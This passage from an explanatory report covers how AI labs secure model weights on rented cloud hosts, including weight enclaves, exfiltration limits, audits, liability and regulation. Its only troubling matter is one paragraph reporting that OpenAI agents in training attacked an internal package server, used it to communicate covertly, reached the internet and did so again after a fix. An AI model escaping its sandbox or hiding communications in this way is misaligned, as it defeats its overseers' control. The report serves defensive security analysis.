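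The SL5 draft relies much less on the processor. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, for defense against the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It aims to make this level achievable for labs by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google Cloud, though the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

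Under the draft, a lab would keep its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves." Each enclave would be an isolated network of machines in a single building, rather than a protected area in a processor. It would have no internet connection and would run only code the lab had tested and signed. Engineers couldn't freely type commands into it. Hardware would also limit how much data could leave, so copying the weights would take too long even if every other defense failed.

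Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number for that limit. The table shows the tradeoff for weights of 500 gigabytes, assuming about six bytes per word of text.

| Outbound limit per second | Time to copy the weights | Text the model could send per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | About 19 months | 1,700 words |
| 1 megabyte | About 6 days | 170,000 words |
| 100 megabytes | 83 minutes | 17 million words |

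A strict limit on outgoing data could work for a model that a small group of researchers uses, but probably not for one that serves millions of customers. The draft is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, whose best models might work mostly inside the company. Labs could use less of the allowance by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. The limit does little to protect a short secret, such as a password or a description of a new training method, which could leave in less than a second.

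Keeping each enclave in one building also makes it harder to train one model across several data centers, as labs may want to do. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical drives, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge could make such training infeasible.

The draft would also require two staff members with the highest level of vetting to be in the building at all times, and one of them to escort any outside technician. This addresses the physical attacks more directly than encryption does, since someone would be watching when a technician opened a server. It would work only if the escort could recognize a device that didn't belong there, and Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked that kind of knowledge. A lab would also need far more control over the building than an ordinary cloud customer has.

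### Hardware built only to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model and runs it entirely inside. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for copying the weights. It would protect weights the way a hardware security module protects keys. With no operating system or hypervisor, it would have far fewer parts for an attacker to exploit than a protected server.

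The module is much harder to build than a device that handles keys, because it would need the computing power of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that hardware protection against physical attacks by states would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think a complete module is several years from production and suggest it should slow a model by less than 10%.

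Even with a perfect module, an attacker who can ask the model enough questions can copy much of its ability through distillation. Designers of hardware security modules can draw on decades of research into which operations are safe to allow, but no comparable research exists for AI models. A lab would still have to trust the module's manufacturer, although its customers could arrange to hold the keys themselves.

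### CloakLM's measured costs

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' method for scattering weights in memory, needs no new hardware. It loads the model's layers in random order, spreads each one across separate parts of the AI chip's memory and fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic. The lab's own software keeps a map of where the pieces are.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the chip's memory in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic also meant that copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

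The added delay was small. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and about 36 seconds longer for the largest. Each rearrangement of memory took roughly 1.5 seconds per chip. Once a model was running, the researchers measured no slowdown in its answers unless they rearranged the memory very often.

These results are encouraging but don't show that CloakLM would stop a determined thief. The weights remain unencrypted in memory, so someone might find a better way to reassemble them. The researchers lacked the equipment to record traffic to the chip, so they simulated that attack, and they tested it on a small image-style classifier rather than a language model.

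CloakLM also does not protect against a provider that controls the hypervisor, because the provider could read the map and undo the scattering. The method therefore suits bare metal better. Jain and colleagues recommend adding it to confidential computing, which protects against the hypervisor but leaves the chip's memory unencrypted.

### What labs use and what they only plan

| Measure | Status in 2026 |
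|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Available now |
| Protected processors and AI chips | Available now, though most models run without them |
| Confidential computing for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | In development with Microsoft and Amazon |
| SL5 weight enclaves | Draft standard |
| Secure weight module | Proposal |
| CloakLM | Research software |

Cohere already offers customers confidential computing, which according to its *Security Model* is meant to hide their questions and the model's answers from everyone involved in running the service. The larger labs are further behind. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their production systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a 70% chance that both labs will launch such services by mid-2027.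 Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a design and doesn't claim that Claude runs this way.

Anthropic has been more specific about its ordinary defenses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. The company also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

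These measures should make theft harder for outside hackers and Anthropic's own staff, but they protect less against a provider. Blocking outgoing traffic by default resembles the physical cap in SL5, but a default setting is easier to change. Blocking traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights inside the data center.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists two long-term "moonshot" security projects, provable inference and a mock secure research environment. Judging by its name, provable inference would be a way to prove that a machine has run exactly the approved computation, which would be useful on hardware that someone else operates. Both are research projects, so they don't protect Claude's weights yet.

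Anthropic moved the target for the projects' first phase from May 15 to September 30, 2026, so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It aims to complete most of the listed improvements by July 2027, but keeps some details private to avoid helping attackers. It also doubted that isolated networks, the basis of the SL5 draft, would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models that most need an isolated network may be developed before one is ready.

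## What the shared-responsibility model does and does not settle

Encryption can't yet keep a determined host out, so a lab still depends on its providers for part of its security. Providers usually describe their part in a shared-responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS handles everything from the host's operating system and hypervisor to the physical security of its buildings. Customers handle their data, their permissions and any software they install.

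### How the line moves

How AWS and the customer divide security work depends on the service. On EC2, which rents out virtual machines, the customer updates the operating system and applications and configures the firewall that AWS supplies. With S3 storage or the DynamoDB database, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still decides who may read the data and which encryption options to use.

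Which company must fix a flaw therefore depends on the lab's setup. If a lab rents a virtual machine from a provider that uses KVM, the provider must patch a flaw such as Januscape. A lab that runs KVM on bare metal must install the patch itself. If the lab sells its model through a provider's platform, the provider is again responsible for the patch, and the lab may never learn whether the platform used the faulty code.

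Google Cloud believes the usual model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes." It offers a variant called shared fate, in which it supplies ready-made secure configurations, recommends particular settings and helps customers buy cyber insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. This should help a company that might otherwise leave a storage bucket public. But most of it helps customers with their own share of the security work and doesn't let them inspect Google's. Under the insurance, Google also shares less of a customer's fate than the name suggests, because the insurers would pay for the customer's loss.

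### Four meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for a task can mean having to do the work, being able to check it, bearing the loss if it goes wrong, or having to explain the failure. The shared-responsibility model assigns only the duty to do the work. The table applies all four meanings to tasks from earlier examples, under a provider's standard terms.

| Task | Does the work | Can check it | Bears most of the loss | Explains a failure |
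|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a storage bucket to private | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Enforce the private setting | Provider | Provider and its auditors | Lab | Provider |
| Update the operating system on bare metal | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Protect the keys that sign staff tokens | Identity provider | Identity provider and its auditors | Lab | Identity provider |

The lab bears most of the loss in every row, including those where it can neither do the work nor check it.

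The shared-responsibility model would be enough if every task had one owner, the owner could perform it, the customer could verify that the provider did its part, and whoever failed at a task paid for the damage. Each condition fails at least some of the time.

### Tasks that fall between two companies

AWS's model clearly divides responsibility for ordinary maintenance. AWS and its customers both install updates, for example, but on different software. Responsibility is much less clear after a break-in. Google Cloud acknowledges that in incident management the provider's and customer's duties "aren't easily defined," and that many investigations need the provider's close help.

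Sometimes either the provider or the customer could do a task, and neither does it. Before the Okta attacks of 2023, both Okta and its customers could have removed the session tokens from the support files.

A provider's mistake can also create work for its customers, as when the Cosmos DB flaw left them to replace their own database keys.

The shared-responsibility model also assumes two parties, and AI hosting often involves more. For example, Notion could agree on duties with Fireworks AI, but not with the unnamed cloud company behind it.

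### Watching an account without the logs

A lab has to notice when someone misuses its accounts, which often requires the provider's logs. In 2023 the State Department detected intruders in its email only because it had paid for a premium log. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that charging extra for such logs "should stop."

The Board recommended that providers log every access to a customer's business data, including their own, let the customer see the logs at no extra cost, and keep them for at least six months. Logging the provider's own access matters most for inherited risk, because it would let a lab see what the provider's staff had opened.

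Microsoft has moved some way towards this. It extended the more detailed logs to customers without the premium license and raised its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The Board found that other providers also lacked comparable logs for some types of critical data, so the problem wasn't only Microsoft's pricing.

Providers also need good logs for their own duties. Microsoft couldn't determine how its signing key had leaked because it no longer had the evidence. The Board recommended keeping records of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. That might still have been too short, because the stolen key's certificate expired in April 2021, and a provider counting from that date could have deleted the records in April 2023, about two months before the State Department noticed the intrusion. The Board suggested keeping some especially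 valuable logs for ten years or more, which looks like the safer rule for signing keys.

### What auditors examine

Customers can't inspect AWS's data centers themselves, but they can use its audit and compliance documents in their own evaluations. The most common such document in the industry is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months.

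Suppose a provider's staff made 3,000 requests for access to customers' systems last year. The accountants might pick 25 at random and confirm that someone approved each one. This would probably reveal whether managers routinely skip approvals, but if a thief made one of the requests using a forged approval, the chance that the sample even includes it is 25 in 3,000, or less than 1%.

The SOC 2 criteria are also general. They require a company to restrict access to its systems, but they don't require accountants to check whether a mail service compares a token's issuer with its signing key. The company describes its own system, and under the carve-out method it can leave a supplier's controls out of the report. A lab that reads an AI platform's SOC 2 report may therefore learn little about the cloud company that hosts the platform.

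The US government's FedRAMP program goes into more technical detail. It draws its requirements from NIST's catalog of security controls, and government staff review the evidence. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the government's requirements did not consistently include sound handling of signing keys or tokens, so a provider could pass and still have the weaknesses that the 2023 intruders used. The Board wanted FedRAMP to re-review widely used services periodically and to bring in government experts for special reviews after serious incidents.

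Reviewers also have trouble getting the evidence they ask for. ProPublica reported that Microsoft failed for years to supply the encryption documents that FedRAMP's reviewers wanted for GCC High, a version of its cloud for sensitive government work. An internal report described a "lack of confidence in assessing" the product's security. FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with what ProPublica called a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*).

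GCC High's approval shows that a service can be officially approved even when reviewers couldn't tell whether it was secure, though this doesn't prove that GCC High was insecure. Most private customers see only the approval and would have less power than the US government to demand the missing documents.

Audits are still useful because they should catch the kind of neglect SemiAnalysis found at some neoclouds, such as software two years out of date. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications, which should screen out careless providers. But Anthropic hasn't published the audit results, and the certifications wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw in a hypervisor.

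### Who pays when a provider fails

Standard cloud contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. AWS's customer agreement has long limited the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the service that gave rise to the claim. It also excludes lost profits and most indirect losses.

Suppose a small lab spends $20 million a year on AWS servers and loses a model that cost $500 million to train. Even if AWS were entirely at fault, the lab could recover at most $20 million, or 4% of the training cost. It could recover nothing for the customers it lost to whoever copied the model. The limit could be much lower if a court blamed a different service. AWS doesn't charge for its identity and permissions service, so a lawyer could argue that the limit for a failure there is close to zero.

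A lab that pays a provider billions a year has a much higher limit under the same formula, and it can presumably negotiate better terms. For such a lab, the exclusion of lost profits may matter more than the limit. The lab would also have to prove that the thief came in through the provider, and most of the evidence would be in the provider's logs.

Providers have a fair argument for limiting their liability. One failure in a control plane could harm every customer at once, so a provider that promised to cover all losses might go bankrupt from a single incident. It would also have to charge everyone more, including customers with little worth stealing. A provider that causes a serious breach will lose business even if it owes little in damages.

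But that pressure works only if customers learn about the failure and can leave. Moving a training cluster of a hundred thousand chips takes a long time, and few other companies could host it. The contract between a lab and its host also doesn't cover harm to third parties, such as the victims of a terrorist who used stolen weights to help make a weapon.

### Who has to explain a failure

The shared-responsibility model doesn't require a provider to tell customers what went wrong. Microsoft went months without correcting its inaccurate explanation of how one of its keys was stolen. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal information protected by attorney-client privilege.

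Even prompt notices may fail. Some victims of the 2023 intrusion thought Microsoft's warnings were spam or phishing. The law also restricted what Microsoft could share, so the company couldn't immediately tell agencies which of their employees' personal accounts had been compromised, and it suggested that the government get a warrant. The Board proposed a distinctive alert on victims' phones, like the ones police use for missing children. It also wanted providers to state what they didn't yet know and to correct their mistakes promptly.

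Another problem was that cloud flaws often left no public record. Security teams track software flaws by CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalog developed around software that customers install and update themselves. When a provider repaired a flaw in its own service, customers had nothing to install, so the flaw often got no number. The Cosmos DB flaw of 2021, for example, never received one.

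The Board recommended CVE numbers for all cloud flaws, including those that need no action by customers. A lab has nothing to fix in those cases, but it can use a provider's record of flaws when deciding where to put its most valuable models. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would start issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, and Google Cloud made a similar change that November. The actor-token flaw in Entra ID got its number in September 2025 under Microsoft's new practice.

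This is an improvement, though narrower than the Board asked for. Both companies limited the change to critical flaws, and the provider generally decides which ones are critical. A provider that discloses its flaws honestly may also look worse than one that discloses few.

### The case for the model

Much of this criticism concerns something the model's designers never intended it to do. Nick Godfrey, a security director at Google Cloud, says in Dark Reading's *What Is the Shared Fate Model?* (2024) that the model was meant to define which responsibilities belong to the provider and which to the customer. It does this fairly well. A company that moves to the cloud expecting the provider to update its applications has made a dangerous mistake, which a simple diagram can correct.

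Providers also argue that customers cause most breaches. Google Cloud states that misconfiguration is the direct cause of most breaches and cites a Cloud Security Alliance report. The report is odd support for that claim because it ranks threats by how much surveyed security professionals worried about them, rather than by how many breaches they caused, and misconfiguration came third.

The claim is probably true anyway. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other companies. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. Mandiant found no break-in at Snowflake itself. The customers could have required a second sign-in step on the accounts the thieves entered, but had not.

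Snowflake could also have required that step and later began to do so. This is the best argument for shared fate, because a provider can prevent many customers' errors by changing a default. But a frontier lab can learn little about its inherited risk from how often customers make mistakes. A lab with a strong security team will make fewer basic errors than the average customer, so the provider's failures will account for a larger share of its remaining risk. Provider failures are less common, but they can affect far more organizations. One careless customer usually exposes one company, while the actor-token flaw exposed nearly every organization that used Entra ID.

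Large customers can negotiate some of the protections that the shared-responsibility model leaves out. Anthropic's security terms for its hosts go beyond that model, and a lab with enough money could also ask for its own auditors or faster notice after a break-in. Large customers don't always succeed, though, as the US Defense Department's experience with Microsoft's engineers in China showed.

### What the law requires of labs

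The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its "physical infrastructure," with no exception for infrastructure the developer rents. A lab can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

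The code commits signatories to protect their models from theft throughout the models' lives, and lists insiders among the threats to consider. A lab is therefore answerable for weights stored on a cloud provider's machines, even though it can protect the data center only through its contract with the provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the code, but as developers of their own models, so the code doesn't make them answerable for the weights they store for other labs.

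California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also puts the duty on the lab. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, for this purpose.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is unclear. Even the maximum is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The developer also writes the promises that the state will hold it to, and a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was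 18%. These scores suggest that regulators will often have little specific text to enforce. They don't show that any company's security is poor, because they measure written commitments across all of risk management.

The EU code and SB 53 also differ on when a lab should report a theft. Under the EU code, a signatory should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, including a theft of weights. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under either one, a lab can't report a theft that its provider hasn't noticed or hasn't told it about.

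### How the EU supervises cloud providers

Providers have legal duties of their own in Europe. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and to warn national authorities of significant incidents within 24 hours. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further for finance. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to write security duties into their technology contracts, including, for critical services, rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

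DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The supervisors can demand documents and inspect a provider's premises. A provider that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months.

This is the closest thing in law to the checking a lab can't do itself. The supervisors' recommendations don't bind the provider, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. Such an order would cost a large cloud company far more than SB 53's fines would cost a lab.

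DORA is meant to protect the financial system, so AI labs benefit only indirectly. If an inspector finds a weakness in how AWS manages its hypervisors, the repair will probably protect Anthropic too. But labs have no right to see the inspector's findings, and supervisors have no particular reason to examine clusters that only AI labs use. Most neoclouds aren't on the list of providers supervised under DORA.

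### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that could investigate a provider and publish its findings. The board began work in 2022 and completed three reviews, including one of Lapsus$, the group behind the 2022 intrusion at Okta's contractor. It could not compel testimony, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

On January 20, 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources." Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that this removed the Board's members from outside government. TechTarget reported that former members could reapply, but also that an unnamed senior official had accused advisory committees of pushing agendas that undermined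 national security.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. The Board never finished that review. In May 2025, four senators urged the department to re-establish it (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

Nothing had replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board by late November 2026, according to Rosenzweig (2026) in *Quo iisti CSRB?*. Microsoft's Outlook service had just failed for nearly a day, in the same week as disruptions at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem. Rosenzweig accepted that such explanations might be accurate but wanted an independent body to test them. The Board had wanted CISA to check providers' safeguards every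 year, but Rosenzweig noted that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025.

Congress has at least two proposals for a successor to the old Board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would have five members, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers and forensic experts. Unlike the old Board, it could issue subpoenas. It would not assign legal fault, which might make companies more willing to speak openly. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on another proposal, which has support from both parties.

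Neither bill has become law. Markey's mainly covers attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, but its new board would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain and could probably examine a lab's cloud host as part of that work. A repeat of the 2023 email intrusion might fall outside the board's remit, because people rather than AI agents carried out that attack, using a stolen key.

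## Whether renting leaves a lab less secure than owning

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a company's model weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. This is true on one condition, but the same limit applies to a lab that owns its data centers, since the lab is then the host. Owning might still look safer, because contracts, audits and regulators give a lab only partial control over the security of outside hosts.

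### The weakest-host inequality

The condition is that anyone who takes control of a host can read the weights. Every takeover then means a loss, so the chance of losing the weights can't be lower than the chance of a takeover at the weakest host. If p₁ to pₙ are the yearly chances of a takeover at each of n hosts:

P(loss) ≥ the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The actual chance is usually higher, because a thief can try every host and also go through the lab's staff. The numbers in this table are invented and leave out the lab's own failures. The last column shows what the numbers would mean if they described outages instead of takeovers.

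| Hosts and their yearly chance of failure | Chance that a thief gets the weights | Chance that every host is down |
|---|---|---|
| One host at 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent hosts at 1% each | About 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two hosts at 1% and one at 5%, all independent | 6.9% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Three hosts at 1% each, with half of each host's risk from a shared cause | 2% | About 1 in 200 |

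With three independent hosts, the chance that all of them keep the thief out is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, which leaves a 3% chance of a loss. In the third row, most of the risk comes from the weak host. Dropping it would cut the lab's risk from 6.9% to 2%, while halving the risk at both of the better hosts would cut it only to 5.9%.

The shared cause in the last row could be a flaw in a processor that all three hosts use. A shared cause makes theft less likely than it would be with independent hosts, because a thief who already has the weights gains nothing by taking them again, but it makes a total outage far more likely.

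Keeping copies at several hosts helps availability, because a service keeps running if any one host works, but it harms secrecy, because a leak at any one host exposes the secret. Extra suppliers improve secrecy only when a thief has to get past all of them. For example, the draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires links between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If each device had an independent 1% chance of failing, both would fail 0.01% of the time.

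The inequality is weaker if a takeover doesn't always expose the weights. If one takeover in five did, a host with a 1% chance of a takeover would add only a 0.2% chance of exposure. Confidential computing is meant to bring that fraction close to zero. The real fraction is unknown, though the intruders at Fireworks AI took a few customers' unfinished weights.

Habryka worried about a weak host too. When Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude, he guessed that many more kinds of attackers could now reach the weights, because Microsoft's data centers had a worse reputation. He said he was "really not confident" of this, and reputation is weak evidence. But even a host as secure as the others would have added some risk.

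### Why a lab's own data centers might be worse

A lab that stops renting takes on its host's security work, and the largest hosts have far more people and experience for it than a lab does. Microsoft says it has tens of thousands of security engineers, while Anthropic temporarily added about 150 people to security and related work in 2026. Amazon and Google also design their own servers and AI chips, so they can build in protections that a lab would have to request from a supplier.

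Hyperscalers also see more attacks. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that the company analyzes over 400 trillion network flows a day, and that in 2025 it blocked more than 300 million attempts to maliciously encrypt customers' stored files. AWS can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest.

These figures measure effort better than results. Microsoft's engineers have far more products to defend than a lab does, and neither AWS nor Google noticed the Amsterdam researchers' attacks on their processors for months. A large provider is also a more attractive target, because one flaw can give an attacker access to many customers' accounts.

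Still, labs have made serious mistakes in systems they control. Nanos and colleagues describe the events before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On May 8, 2026, an AI agent in training attacked Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to its sandbox. Other agents began using Artifactory to exchange messages, and by May 26 they had reached the internet. OpenAI discovered this only on July 4, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory. It fixed the problem, but the agents were exchanging messages again four days later, and OpenAI didn't detect their new intrusion until July 19.

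These intruders were OpenAI's own models and started inside its systems, so the case is only indirect evidence of how well the lab could defend a data center against outsiders. But it shows that a frontier lab can miss an intrusion for eight weeks.

Weights can also leak from places other than data centers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND (2024) counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. Both models leaked after the companies had given copies to outsiders, and the hosts weren't to blame.

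For most labs, a good hyperscaler is probably safer against outside hackers than a data center the lab runs itself for the first time. Owning has a clearer advantage against a host's executives, who would no longer have access to the machines. A lab that owns some machines and rents others gets only part of that advantage, because a thief can choose the weakest site.

### What owners still buy from others

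Few AI companies own everything they use. Nanos and colleagues list Google, Meta and SpaceX among the companies that rent AI chips from neoclouds, even though all three own large data centers. The hyperscalers Microsoft and Amazon also rent from neoclouds, so a lab that chooses a hyperscaler to avoid neoclouds could still end up on a neocloud's machines unless its contract rules this out.

A lab that owned its data center would avoid the risks from a host's hypervisor, control plane and executives, but would still depend on chip makers and probably on another company's sign-in service. It would still buy processors, network cards and management controllers, along with their firmware. It couldn't repair a flaw in a processor, and might have to wait for a supplier to fix the firmware. It would probably also use outside contractors for some repairs.

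### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed a common scale for comparing such arrangements. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

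| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The levels apply to both rented and owned machines. RAND's researchers averaged experts' judgments and noted some significant disagreements, so the scale is better for setting goals than for calculating the chance of a theft. They also assumed that a commercial model has to be available online almost all the time, which makes the model hard to isolate no matter who owns the machines.

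Later work has concentrated on the highest level, SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The task force behind the SL5 draft, founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs have to plan buildings and hardware years ahead. An owner can order a suitable building, while a renter has to persuade a host to build one. Both need chip makers to add security features early in a chip's design, which should be easier for Google because it designs its own chips.

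Ownership makes less difference to the security of research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods that make AI systems better. These methods are found in documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief might learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A lab that owns all its chips but rents its email and staff sign-in could still have these methods stolen through a provider.

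### What AI audits of providers' code have found

A lab's AI audit can cover only the provider code that is public, such as AWS's Firecracker, in which Anthropic reported a flaw. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes what Microsoft's AI scanner found in Linux, which includes the KVM hypervisor that AWS and Google build on. The work led to 59 reports and 38 accepted fixes, and the researchers built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. A lab could search the same code, but it would still depend on the provider to install any fix and couldn't see the provider's own changes to the code.

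Providers can search their private code themselves. Microsoft's scanner, MDASH, uses more than 100 specialized AI agents to find possible flaws, argue over them and try to prove they are real. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH helped find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, and found all 21 planted flaws in a test without a false alarm.

By June, Microsoft's teams were using MDASH, an AI tool, to audit Azure, Microsoft's identity software and its hypervisor, Hyper-V. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists ten flaws that MDASH found that month. Three were in Hyper-V and one was in Active Directory, which many organizations use for sign-in. Azure's customers can't audit these systems as Azure runs them, but the findings are direct evidence that a provider can use AI to audit the layers its customers rent.

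It's also evidence that the layers had serious flaws. In July, Microsoft fixed one in Hyper-V's networking that let an attacker in a virtual machine take over the host, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Another 2026 alert, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, lists a flaw in Entra ID rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity and one in Azure's sign-in service for consumer applications rated 10. The alert doesn't name the finders, so it's unclear whether they used AI.

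Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 fixes in 2026 by November 10, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Most of them are for products that customers install, so the total is weak evidence of how much safer Azure has become.

Attackers haven't exploited many more previously unknown flaws so far. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. Childs (2026) says in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that AI is better at working backwards from a published fix than at attacking software whose code is private. If so, a hyperscaler has an advantage when it repairs its own service without publishing anything for attackers to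 study. But outsiders do find flaws in private code with AI's help. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that a researcher using Claude found the one flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were already exploiting.

Other hosts have published less. AWS says Mythos Preview found ways to strengthen critical code that AI tools were already reviewing continuously, but gives no numbers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before. Anthropic sells the model and rents from both companies, so independent figures would be more convincing.

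Finding a flaw doesn't make customers safer until someone fixes it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to internal records that ProPublica reviewed. It also found hundreds of serious flaws in other Microsoft products, and most of those were still unfixed in mid-May. Microsoft was repairing the worst flaws first, but an attacker can sometimes combine several minor ones into a serious attack. One employee seemed to take comfort in thinking attackers wouldn't have the source code, but colleagues pointed out that hackers had obtained parts of it over the years.

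Open-source projects had the same problem. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their developers, who had fixed 75. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized the low number of repairs and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had already said that most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but it also acknowledged that developers were overloaded.

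### Which failures a code audit could have prevented

A perfect audit of a provider's code would still miss many of the failures that have harmed or endangered cloud customers.

| Failure | What went wrong | Would a code audit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Missing token check; old key still valid; unexplained key theft | With the missing check |
| Okta support, 2022 and 2023 | Contractor's computer; password in a personal account; tokens in support files | Very little |
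| Entra ID actor tokens, 2025 | Old interface didn't check the tenant | Yes |
| Cosmos DB, 2021 | Weak isolation; certificates that opened too much | Partly |
| Januscape, 2026 | Flaw in KVM | Yes |
| Oracle login servers, 2025 | Probably a known flaw on old servers | No, the servers needed updating |
| Railway, 2026 | Unknown flaw, then a credential with too much access | With the first step |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Internal credentials; then a failure at an unnamed host | Unclear |
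| Neocloud tests, 2026 | Old software and wrong settings | No, but a check of settings would |
| Microsoft's engineers in China; Linwei Ding | Staff access | No |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Design of processors' memory encryption | No |

The answer is a clear yes only for the actor tokens and Januscape, and researchers reported both flaws. Every known theft in the table involved a stolen key or credential, an old server or a dishonest employee. This pattern could be misleading, because a thief who uses an unknown code flaw is less likely to get caught. But it suggests that even excellent code audits would leave much of a lab's inherited risk in place.

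But AI can check more than code. A simple program could have detected that Microsoft's 2016 key was still on a public list two years after its certificate expired. AWS says AI has cut the average time its engineers spend analyzing security logs from six hours to seven minutes. Such tools could help a provider notice a careless or bribed employee, but they wouldn't stop an executive who can order staff to ignore the alerts.

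### What a lab can still do

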